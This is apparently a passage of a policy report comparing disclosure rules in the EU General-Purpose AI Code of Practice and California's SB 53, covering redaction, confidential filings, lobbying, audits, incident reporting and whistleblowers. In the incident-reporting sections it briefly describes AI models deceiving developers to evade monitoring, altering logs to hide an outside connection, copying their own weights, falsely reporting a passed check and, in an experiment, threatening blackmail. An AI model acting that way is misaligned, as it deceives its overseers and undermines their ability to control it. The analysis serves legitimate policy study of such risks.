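The documentation form covers all general-purpose models except some open-source ones and contains the technical description that Article 53 requires. Under the November 2024 draft, developers already had to keep such documentation up to date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) put the requirements into a single form.

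The form is fairly short, with about 20 words for the model's architecture, 100 for its main design choices and 200 for the training process. Developers would have to give some numbers to two significant figures, including the amount of training data, computing power and energy. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and a button would generate a version with only the items for downstream providers.

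Downstream providers receive their items without asking, but the AI Office must request the items it wants, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is "strictly necessary" for its task at the time. Its access is therefore narrower than for safety plans, which it receives in full by default. An official who does not already suspect a problem with a model's training data has little reason to request that part of the form, and may have trouble showing that the request is strictly necessary.

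Oliver and Bommasani encouraged developers to think about publishing some or all of what they had documented, but did not require it. The only thing a developer had to put on its website was an address where officials and customers could send requests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group that took part in three of the working groups, complained in its comments on the third draft that providers would have to disclose nothing to the public beyond "contact details".

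The complaint describes the draft accurately, but the Act is mostly responsible. Article 53 requires developers to provide documentation on request and does not require them to publish it. If the experts had written a compulsory public form into the Code, they would have gone beyond the law they were meant to explain. The final Code kept the form, and developers still had to provide documentation only on request, so neither audience seems to have gained or lost much. For models with systemic risk, the experts put some of the more demanding items in the safety chapter. Developers of these models must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release, and give it to the AI Office on request.

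### The copyright policy

The Act requires each developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The developer must also find and respect opt-outs, the notices authors and publishers use to exclude their works from text and data mining. In the March 2025 draft of the Code, developers committed to drawing up, updating and implementing such a policy. The commitment did not mention publishing the policy or filing it with the AI Office.

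The Code of Practice changed to the public's disadvantage, and the evidence for this is better than for the other documents. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces the changes from the second draft to the third. The second draft required a developer that bought or downloaded a dataset to carry out "copyright due diligence" on it, while the third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The investigation also records that the experts weakened the commitments to publish information on how a company respects opt-outs.

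Only the last of these changes is about publication. But the weaker duty on datasets also affects disclosure, because a company that investigates less has less to disclose later to a court, a regulator or anyone else.

According to the two groups, Google and Microsoft objected in lobby papers that the earlier copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would reverse the burden of proof. The companies were in effect asking to keep less evidence and hand over less of it, a request that did not depend on claiming trade secrets. An unnamed representative of a non-profit told the investigators that the industry had also resisted outside evaluations, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright."

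### The public summary of training data

The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and the Commission wrote the template for it rather than the 13 experts. A list of every work used in training would help copyright holders enforce their rights, but would also show rivals what data a company had gathered.

Writers wanted the detailed version. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaign groups that without "full title-by-title transparency" authors could neither complain nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs. The campaigners' own experience lends her argument some support. They discovered that at least two of their books had been used to train Meta's Llama 3 because *The Atlantic* had built a search tool for LibGen, a collection of pirated books. A broad coalition of authors, artists and rightholders had raised similar objections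 to the third draft of the Code. *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme einer breiten Koalition von Urhebern, Künstlern und Rechteinhabern* (2025), their joint statement in German, reminded the drafters that lawmakers had imposed duties of transparency and proof on developers and required a sufficiently detailed summary.

Still, this is the only document every developer must publish, and the public is better off with it than with no summary.

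### What companies asked for

In the consultation on the planned Code, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, supported transparency through model cards but warned that overly rigid requirements could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The warning does not distinguish between publishing information and sending it to the regulator.

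A paper from the spring of 2025 is more specific. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* is an unsigned document from the German parliament's lobbying register. Its author asked the experts to cut or soften four items in the documentation form, on the ground that they "implicate trade secrets without clear value for regulatory outcomes":

1. how the model's architecture departs from standard ones;
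2. the exact amount of data, for which the author proposed ranges;
3. the methods and models used to generate synthetic data;
4. the computing power the model consumes when it runs.

The request is surprising because the form was never going to be public. Officials would have had to ask for most of its sensitive items and keep them confidential. The lobbyist was therefore using trade secrets as an argument against telling the regulator, which Anthropic had not done in California a year earlier. Perhaps the lobbyist doubted that the AI Office could keep the information confidential, or thought that information can't leak if companies never write it down. The stated argument about "regulatory outcomes" is fairer, because even a small risk of a leak is too much if officials have no use for the number.

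The author won at most a change of wording on architecture. The description required by the safety chapter no longer includes the phrase about departures from standard architectures, but the model report must contain whatever the AI Office needs to understand a material change in risk, and Samwald and colleagues gave novel architectures as an example. An important departure would therefore reach the AI Office automatically, whereas under the form officials would have had to request it.

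Three of the author's other requests were about burden, and they could have reduced what officials learn by more than the four trade-secret items:

- The author wanted to remove "adequacy assessments" of individual models. These would have given officials capability forecasts and risk plans four weeks after the company notified them of a model, often before training had finished. The author argued that so early a picture would be incomplete and misleading. The final Code has no separate commitment on adequacy, and developers assess the adequacy of their overall safety plan instead. Officials seem to have lost an early look at each model, though they still get the company's estimates of when it will reach a new tier of risk.
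- The author wanted companies to report only confirmed incidents and no near misses. The experts mostly agreed. A near miss no longer needs a report of its own, but the report on a real incident must include patterns that appear connected to it, and these can include data on near misses.
- The author wanted outside evaluation to be optional. The experts kept it as the normal course, with exceptions. A developer that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its model report, and one that does must attach any available report, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

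Twelve European digital trade associations also objected to the burden, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They called the third draft an encouraging but still insufficient step and found its reporting obligations too cumbersome.

Google raised trade secrets again when it signed the Code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that "requirements that expose trade secrets could chill European model development and deployment", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. He also complained about copyright and slow approvals, and his criticism covered the Act as well as the Code. He probably had the training-data summary and the unredacted model reports in mind. He cannot have meant mainly the published safety summaries, because a company may remove sensitive commercial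 information from those. Google still signed, so it apparently judged the exposure tolerable.

Meta's objections were broader. In a confidential lobby paper that the campaign groups saw, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. By February 2025, five months before the final text, it had announced that it would not sign. Since Meta refused before the text was finished, it was probably objecting to more than one clause. It must still give the regulator its documents under Article 53.

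### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in an investigation published on 30 April 2025 that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in drafting the Code and had used them to weaken it. They relied on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and on lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states.

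The investigators' evidence on access is strong. The experts invited model providers to dedicated workshops, and 15 of the companies on the list, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the investigators that the organisers did not circulate the minutes they had promised. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

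In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers by more than ten to one, but a company that can question a drafter in a small workshop is better placed to influence the code than one of several hundred organisations voting on questions.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part on equal terms and by the same routes (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to accept, because the experts themselves listed the provider workshops as a feature of the process. A better defence would have been that the drafters needed to know whether the companies could carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank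 Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not obliged anyone to include civil society.

In the third draft, several weeks before the investigation appeared, the working-group chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and that they tried to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. The campaigners' main complaint is compatible with this account, because experts without conflicts of interest can still hear one side more often than the other.

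The campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the group, had won a Microsoft partner award. Accenture, which works with several of the big providers, had bought the second firm, Intellera. The third member, the research institute CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. The consultants organised meetings and, according to the investigators' sources, reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of submissions can influence the final text, but the investigators gave no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the two groups took the matter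 to the European Ombudsman in June.

At the end of June, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society also alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received exclusive access to the latest text. They did not say how they knew. If this was true, these companies could comment on the latest wording of Measure 10.2 while everyone else was still discussing the March draft. Nemitz and Oueslati also thought that officials had come to judge the Code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let the companies bargain by threatening not to sign.

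The clearest sign of influence on the text is in the list of risks. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. According to the campaigners, eight current and former Members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to the Commission about the resulting loophole. Fortune (2025) reported in March that some lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared a retreat under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

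This affected disclosure, although it was not a request for confidentiality. A developer's report covers the systemic risks the developer has identified. If the developer does not have to look for discrimination, it has no results on discrimination to send to the AI Office or summarise for the public. The final text restored some of the requirement to look for it. Developers must draw on a list of possible risks that includes risks to fundamental rights and non-discrimination, but they decide for themselves which of those count as systemic for their model.

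The investigation predates the final text and contains little about the confidentiality clauses beyond the weakened publication of opt-out compliance. The campaigners did not claim that companies had obtained the condition on public summaries or the exception for sensitive commercial information. If companies mainly wanted secrecy from the state, their better access did not secure it, because the final safety chapter lets the AI Office read nearly everything.

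## The redaction clause and confidential reports in SB 53 (California, 2025)

Under the EU Code, officials receive almost everything and the public gets a summary. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish their safety plans and gives officials no express right to read more than the public does. Senator Scott Wiener's office drew a similar contrast in a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, which described EU disclosures as going privately to a government agency and SB 53's as "more high level" but public.

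SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The July 2025 version of the bill would have made them publish these assessments. The redaction clause hardly changed that summer, although trade groups asked for a wider one.

### The working group's advice

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led Newsom's working group on frontier models. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is based on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Roughly, this means companies would keep managing their own risks but disclose enough for others to check their work. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the group also recommended balancing transparency against considerations such as security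 risks.

The experts mostly wanted more disclosure. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, they named five areas where developers should disclose more: data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models after release. They cited a 2024 index that gave major companies an average transparency score of 34% for training data and 31% for risk reduction.

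Legislative staff quoted the experts at length in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. In one passage, the experts point to the tobacco industry and argue that policymakers and outside experts should have access to what AI companies know about their models' risks. In another, about models in internal use, they warn that capable systems may learn to get around the mechanisms meant to oversee them. They call for oversight of internal testing but do not specify whether the public or a regulator should provide it.

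The experts thought developers could publish general details about risks without harming security, especially risks that other models had already demonstrated. But they advised sharing specific details about concrete vulnerabilities first with the people able to fix them, and only then with a wider audience, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

The working group endorsed no bill, but Wiener built SB 53 on its report. In his statement for the July hearing, he said the bill would make developers publish their safety plans "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". He used nearly the same words in September, and so did his office in the press release. The phrase is a little misleading, because the bill allows redactions but does not require them, and only one of the five grounds for redaction protects intellectual property, in the form of trade secrets. Wiener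 was evidently offering redaction to companies as a reason to accept publication.

### The redaction clause from July to September

The duties to publish a safety plan and a transparency report seem to have entered SB 53 with amendments of 8 July, and the redaction clause was in that version. A developer could redact a published document where necessary to:

1. protect its trade secrets;
2. protect its cybersecurity;
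3. protect public safety;
4. protect the national security of the United States;
5. comply with federal or state law.

The clause originally required a large developer that redacted a document to "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature enacted it almost word for word. The only real difference is that the enacted clause applies to every "frontier developer" instead of every "large developer", because the final law also requires a short transparency report from companies that have frontier models but annual revenues of $500 million or less.

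The requirements for what developers must publish changed much more than the redaction clause did. The July version of the bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures, safeguards and security practices "in specific detail". At the committee's suggestion, Wiener also agreed to make them publish their danger thresholds and say whether each new model had reached one. The final law requires large developers to describe how they "approach" ten subjects, including thresholds, and to summarize their risk assessments and the results in their transparency reports.

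For the fictional developer with 100 virology problems, this could matter more than any change to the redaction clause. Under the amended July text, it would have had to publish its threshold of 60, or black the number out and give a reason. Under the final law, it could perhaps write that it sets a threshold for virology and reviews it every year, and that the new model stayed below it, without giving either the 60 or the score of 52. Since the developer would have redacted nothing, readers would see no blacked-out text and get no reason for the omission.

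It is unclear whether the attorney general would accept such a thin description. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed because not all developers report enough. But the law only encourages developers to match industry best practices in their transparency reports.

A developer must describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The fictional developer would probably write that it had removed a description of how it stores model weights to protect its cybersecurity. If the topic itself were sensitive, it could say less.

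Chamber of Progress, which also opposed this bill, argued in July that publishing these explanations could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. The July text already limited the explanations, so lawmakers had largely dealt with this objection before the group raised it. The limit's main weakness is that a company could use it to explain almost nothing, and readers could not tell whether the omissions were justified. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may deter the worst abuses, such as redacting a plan so that the remaining text gives a false impression. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

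### The clause compared with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | "Reasonably necessary" | "Necessary" |
| Grounds | Public safety, trade secrets, information that is confidential under state and federal law | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with federal or state law |
| Explanation to readers | None | Character and justification of each redaction |
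| Keeping the original | While the model is available, plus five years | Five years |
| Unredacted access | The attorney general on request, and a yearly auditor | No express right for anyone |

SB 53 lists more grounds for redaction than SB 1047, but they allow little more in practice. A developer could have redacted most security details under SB 1047 by citing public safety. SB 53's cybersecurity ground goes somewhat further, since the developer need not show that a break-in would endanger anyone outside the company. The legal ground may be narrower, because it covers a redaction only if the developer needs it to comply with a law, while SB 1047 covered information that another law treats as confidential. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's reference to the Civil Code's definition of a trade secret, although a California court would most likely apply that definition anyway.

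The Legislature did not say when the shorter, five-year retention period begins. If it begins at publication, a developer could destroy the unredacted version of a plan while the model it covers is still in use.

The most important difference for the state is that SB 53 does not let the attorney general request unredacted copies, as SB 1047 would have. In July, the committee's staff noted that SB 1047 had included this right but did not remark on its absence from SB 53. Neither of the trade groups' 2025 letters mentions it. The July text had never contained the right, so the groups did not need to ask lawmakers to delete it. The committee's July amendments would have given outside auditors access to all materials produced to comply with the law from 2030, but lawmakers later dropped the audits.

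### Whether the state can read redacted text

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 "does not grant the government the authority to review the redactions". That is true of the bill's text, but the state can probably still see what a company has blacked out in some cases.

The attorney general may sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A safety plan with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, because the law permits only necessary ones. In a civil lawsuit each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, and the redacted text would be the best evidence of whether the redactions were necessary. The developer could ask the judge to restrict who can read it, but would have difficulty keeping it out of the case entirely.

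The attorney general may be able to obtain the unredacted text without suing first. Sections 11180 and following of California's Government Code let the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents while investigating matters within their jurisdiction. SB 53 does not mention subpoenas, but the Legislature wrote that the duties in the bill "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which suggests it meant to leave such powers intact. The duty to keep the unredacted text for five years would also have little purpose if nobody could demand it.

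This access is still much weaker than the attorney general's right under SB 1047 to request any full plan without giving a reason. Under SB 53, someone in the office would have to decide that an investigation was worth opening after reading only the redacted page and the company's explanation of the redactions, and the company could then contest the subpoena in court. Routine checks therefore seem unlikely, and an investigation would more plausibly start with a tip from an employee.

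SB 53 makes excessive redaction easier to punish than SB 1047 would have. A large developer that publishes a non-compliant plan risks a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no one is harmed. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty, though they must publish far less.

### Risk assessments of models in internal use

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them and may never release others. They must publish a transparency report only when they release a model. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside the company could therefore pose risks for months before the public learned of it. Lawmakers tried to fill this gap with risk assessments of internal use.

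The July text required developers to publish "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. Their safety plans would state the schedule for this in days. Developers could redact these assessments on the same grounds as any other published document. The committee's staff wrote that month that the most serious risks might emerge well before release, and that publication would help decision-makers, experts and the public prepare for them.

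This duty had become a confidential filing by the 5 September version of the bill. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Staff again argued that the most serious risks might emerge before release and quoted the working group's warning about systems that get around oversight. They now used both points to support a filing with the state, and dropped the argument that the public needed to prepare.

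With this change, the public lost nearly all access to findings about risks from internal use, though developers must still describe in their safety plans how they assess and manage those risks. Suppose the fictional developer tests its next model during internal use and it solves 70 of the 100 problems, above the danger threshold of 60. Under the July text, the public would have seen this result in the next scheduled assessment, or at least a marked gap with a reason. Under the final law, the result might appear in a summary to the state, but the public would have to wait until the company released the model, if it ever did.

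It is harder to judge whether the state is better informed. Under the July text, officials could have read the same redacted assessment as everyone else. They now receive a summary that the public cannot see, and the redaction clause does not apply to it because it is not published. But a developer can leave things out of a summary without marking the gap or giving a reason. SB 53 sets no minimum content for these summaries and gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to ask for the full assessment.

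Lawmakers had good reasons to take the assessments off company websites. The abilities of an unreleased model are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If they were published, rivals could learn how far ahead the company was, and thieves could learn which model was worth stealing. But these risks don't explain why the state should receive only a summary. Lawmakers could have required developers to file the full assessment under the same protections, as the EU's experts did with model reports.

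### What the public-records exemptions cover

Officials may do different things with each of the three kinds of documents that SB 53 exempts from public-records requests.

| Document | Who receives it | Whether SB 53 lets officials pass it on | Yearly anonymised report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Yes |
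| Employee's report | Attorney general | Yes, to the same recipients | Yes |
| Internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | No express permission | No |

Officials may pass on an incident report or an employee's report, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not give them similar permission to pass on internal-use summaries, and it does not require a yearly report on them. If every major developer wrote in the same quarter that its internal model had evaded oversight, the law would not require anyone to tell lawmakers.

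The exemption was apparently not in the version of 8 July, since the committee staff's summary of it did not mention one. The staff added it in the amendments of 16 July to cover incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of audits. In the same amendments they introduced the yearly anonymised report, a new but limited source of information, because they feared that decision-makers would overlook serious risks if only the attorney general could read about incidents.

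When lawmakers dropped audits and made the internal-use filings confidential, they replaced references to audit summaries with references to internal-use documents, both in the exemption and in the finding that the state constitution requires. They left the rest of the finding unchanged. Its concern about compromising the response to an incident is a sensible reason to withhold an incident report during an emergency. It applies less well to a routine quarterly summary, because there may have been no incident. The finding's other reason, a possible threat to public safety, fits these summaries better.

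The exemption appears to cover incident reports from members of the public too, although nothing in SB 53 stops people from publishing their own. The yearly report is not on the list of exempt documents, so a journalist could presumably request it. It may contain little, because the Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and even a short description of an incident could reveal which company was involved. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

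### What the trade groups asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. The Chamber wrote for a coalition of technology trade groups on 12 July, and the three organisations wrote jointly in September, after the amendments. Only part of each letter concerns secrecy, and the groups also objected at length to the bill's scope, definitions and deadlines.

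The July letter contains three requests about what developers would have to publish:

- The groups wanted less detail in safety plans. They compared a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights to a bank posting the positions of its security cameras and the routines of its guards online. Adopted. The final law no longer asks for "specific detail".
- They wanted no separate transparency report. Developers would use existing documents such as model cards, with a high-level summary of their evaluations and of any third-party assessments. Mostly adopted. The report survived, but a developer may include it in a model card, and summaries of its assessments are enough.
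- They wanted wider grounds for redaction, covering "other confidential or proprietary information". Refused.

The bank comparison leaves out the redaction clause, which would already have let a developer black out the equivalent of the camera positions to protect its cybersecurity. A better argument, which the letter doesn't include, is that the "necessary" test leaves a company unsure how much it may redact, so a company afraid of a penalty might publish something an attacker could use. If so, it is safer to require less disclosure in the first place.

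The groups' request for wider grounds for redaction shows more clearly what they wanted. They described the existing clause as covering trade secrets and cybersecurity, although it also covered public safety, national security and legal compliance. It did not cover commercial information that fails the legal test for a trade secret, which might include an embarrassing test result. The term "proprietary information" could have covered much of that. The groups did not win this change in July or later.

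In September they thanked Wiener for reducing the detail in safety plans and for accepting summaries in transparency reports. But they objected to making developers justify redactions, which they called "less effective" than not requiring disclosure of trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential information at all.

The San Francisco Public Press gives a misleading account of this objection. After noting that SB 1047 had given the attorney general unredacted plans, it reports that the Chamber pushed back against "the process" and preferred no disclosures at all to redactions that needed explaining. But the passage in the September letter does not mention the attorney general's access, and the groups wanted to exempt only certain categories of information from disclosure.

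Even so, under the groups' proposal, readers could not have told that anything was missing from a published plan, which would simply have been shorter, like the EU's public summaries. SB 53 instead leaves a visible gap, and the developer gives a reason for it. A developer that never had to include the information in the plan would also have no unredacted version to keep, which would make a later investigation harder. Companies would have had less paperwork and less risk of drawing attention to a secret, but that benefit is fairly small because the law already lets them shorten an explanation that would reveal too much.

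### The security objection to the confidential summaries

The groups' last complaint about secrecy in September concerned the new filings with the Office of Emergency Services. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They wrote that the rules could make everyone less safe "without ironclad safeguards" and that the governor's working group "warns against this level of disclosure", and quoted its advice on vulnerabilities.

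The quotation does not support the claim, because the working group was advising on how widely and how soon to disclose specific vulnerabilities. By "broader disclosure" it did not mean a confidential summary sent to one state office, and a summary of catastrophic risks need not describe any vulnerability in usable detail. The groups had quoted the same passage in July to oppose detailed public descriptions of security practices, where it was much more relevant. By September lawmakers had removed the requirement for that detail and made the internal-use filings confidential, but the groups still used the quotation. The complaint about the schedule is also overstated, because a developer may choose another reasonable schedule.

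The concern about theft is more serious than this use of the report suggests. The public-records exemption stops journalists and rivals from requesting the summaries, but it doesn't stop hackers from stealing them. Useful filings would show which companies have dangerous models that outsiders don't know about, and perhaps where the controls on those models have failed. An attacker would normally have to break into several well-defended companies to learn this, but the filings put it in one place, at an agency whose main work is emergency management. SB 53 requires the agency to take "all necessary precautions" and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It does not set a technical standard for storing the files or require the agency to warn developers after a breach.

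The bill's supporters did not really answer this. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, wrote with a coalition of other groups before the July hearing, when the assessments were still going to be public. They argued that companies were already doing most of what the bill required, and that its provisions on internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror" the working group's recommendations. That overlap shows that the working group thought the subjects belonged in a safety plan, but not whether a thief could misuse the contents.

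Anthropic's letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in September, is better evidence because the company had more to lose from a leak than a trade association did. The letter listed the confidential summaries among the bill's main requirements and raised no security objection to them, although Anthropic's own secrets would be in the files. The company's opinion was not entirely independent, because it had given Wiener's office technical assistance with the bill. It also said it wanted rivals to follow the same disclosure rules.

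The EU Code also weakens the objection. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed under it to send the AI Office model reports that cover their security measures, and a quarterly summary adds little to that risk. Lawmakers could have reduced the risk further by setting a security standard for the Office of Emergency Services, or by letting officials read the summaries at the company's premises. The groups asked for better safeguards, but the passages that the committee's staff quoted do not propose a specific one.

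## The reporting duties cut from SB 53 in September 2025

Lawmakers made 13 changes to the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing on 11 September. One change made the internal-use summaries confidential. Most of the others reduced what developers must write, report or show to outsiders, without changing the exemptions.

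The committee's list combines two rounds of amendments. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the first round came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August and was included in the 2 September text. The Assembly adopted the second on 5 September.

The higher revenue threshold dates from August, because the 2 September text already contained it. The audits were probably deleted in August too. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's floor analysis of that text, repeats a July paragraph about the committee's additions to the bill, but updates the revenue figure and omits the audits. The San Francisco Public Press dates the change on stolen model weights to 5 September, and its later article on whistleblowers dates the cut in their protection to between 2 and 5 September. The good-faith exception and the lower penalty could date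 from August or September.

| Subject | Text after the July hearing | Enacted law | Round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None | Probably August |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | September |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks | September |
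| False statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and in good faith | Unclear |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | August |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Unclear |

### The deleted audits

The July amendments would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, explained that the requirement would start late to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The auditor could have read the whole plan, including the redacted parts. The enacted law does not require any outsider to read it in full.

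This matters because a large developer must follow its own plan but may have redacted some of the promises in it. The fictional developer, for example, blacked out its rule that two named engineers must approve any copy of the weights. If one engineer starts approving copies alone, the company is breaking its plan and could owe a penalty. An auditor might have noticed, but officials who have seen only the redacted plan don't know the promise exists.

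The public would have learned little directly from the audits, because the July amendments exempted the audit summaries from public-records requests. No one would have learned anything from the audits before 2030, and a later legislature could still restore the duty before then.

Developers must still describe in their safety plans how they approach using third parties to assess risks, and summarise in their transparency reports how far those third parties were involved. But a laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities does not normally check whether the company keeps its promises. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed rules for AI auditors, including a requirement to enrol with a state agency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the bill applied to audits that another state statute requires, so it was no substitute for the clause that lawmakers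 cut from SB 53.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The July text listed four kinds of critical safety incident. All four are still in the law, but lawmakers added conditions to three of them:

- **Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or removal.** In July this was enough by itself. It must now result in death or bodily injury.
- **Loss of control of a model.** In July it counted if it caused death, injury or damage to property. Property damage no longer counts.
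- **Deception of the developer by a model, to get around controls or monitoring.** It must now also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it did not count in July and does not count now.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.** The wording is the same, but lawmakers changed the definition of catastrophic risk.

They both broadened and narrowed that definition. A risk is now catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July text. But the July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". If criminals directed a model step by step through an attack that destroyed $2 billion worth of equipment, the July definition would have covered it, but the enacted one probably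 would not. The difference also affects safety plans and transparency reports, which, like incident reports, deal with catastrophic risk.

Developers now send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Until September, the bill would have required them to report to the attorney general, who can sue a company for failing to report.

### A theft with no injury yet

In a hypothetical case, someone steals a copy of the weights of the fictional developer's newest model. The company notices a week later, and as far as it knows, the thief has not yet hurt anyone.

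Under the July text, the company would have had 15 days to send the attorney general a report with the date, the reason the event qualified and a short description. The enacted law doesn't require it to report the theft unless another category applies. The law does require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life. Read literally, that duty doesn't apply either, because a theft without an injury is not yet a critical safety incident.

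Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a person with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The thief could then ask it virology questions that the public version refuses to answer. Officials could do most to prevent harm in the days after the theft, when the law lets the company stay silent. The company must report if someone is injured later, but it may never learn that its stolen model played a part.

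The state might still learn of the theft if the company or an employee reported it voluntarily. The deception category might also apply if the model had deceived the company's monitoring to copy its weights elsewhere. A company that signed the EU Code would have to tell the AI Office in Brussels, but New York has since adopted California's incident wording.

### Deception counts without an injury

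Developers must still report some deception by their models, even when it has caused no injury. The committee's list refers to "certain categories" of incident that now require actual harm, and deception is not one of them. The San Francisco Public Press's article on whistleblowers describes the one category that requires no injury as accurately predicting a mass-casualty event or extreme financial damage, but the definition instead requires that a model has deceived its developer in a way that shows the risk of such harm has materially increased.

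For example, a model that writes code inside the company might alter the logs that its monitors read, to hide a connection it opened to an outside server. If this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company must report it within 15 days, even though nobody is hurt. The weak point is that the company first judges whether the risk is high enough to report, and officials have nothing to review if it doesn't report.

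The added condition is easier to defend here than an injury requirement would be. Without it, a developer might have had to report a coding model that skipped a required check and claimed to have passed it. Most of the striking examples in the committee's September analysis, such as a model that threatened to blackmail an engineer, come from experiments and would probably have been exempt under the July version too.

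### Whistleblowers

The July version of the bill protected employees and contractors who reported dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk from making such reports. The law now protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Committee staff noted that this leaves out red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors who are not employees.

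An outside tester may be best placed to notice that a company is withholding something. Suppose the fictional developer publishes a score of 52 on its virology problems, and a contractor knows that the same model solved 70 in a later run. The July text would have barred the company from using its contract to stop the testing firm from telling the attorney general, but SB 53 as enacted lacks that protection.

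Employees lose less than it appears, because California's Labor Code already protects employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. An accountant who discovers that the company never published a required report should therefore still be protected, but one who learns of a danger that breaks no law has lost the protection that the July text offered.

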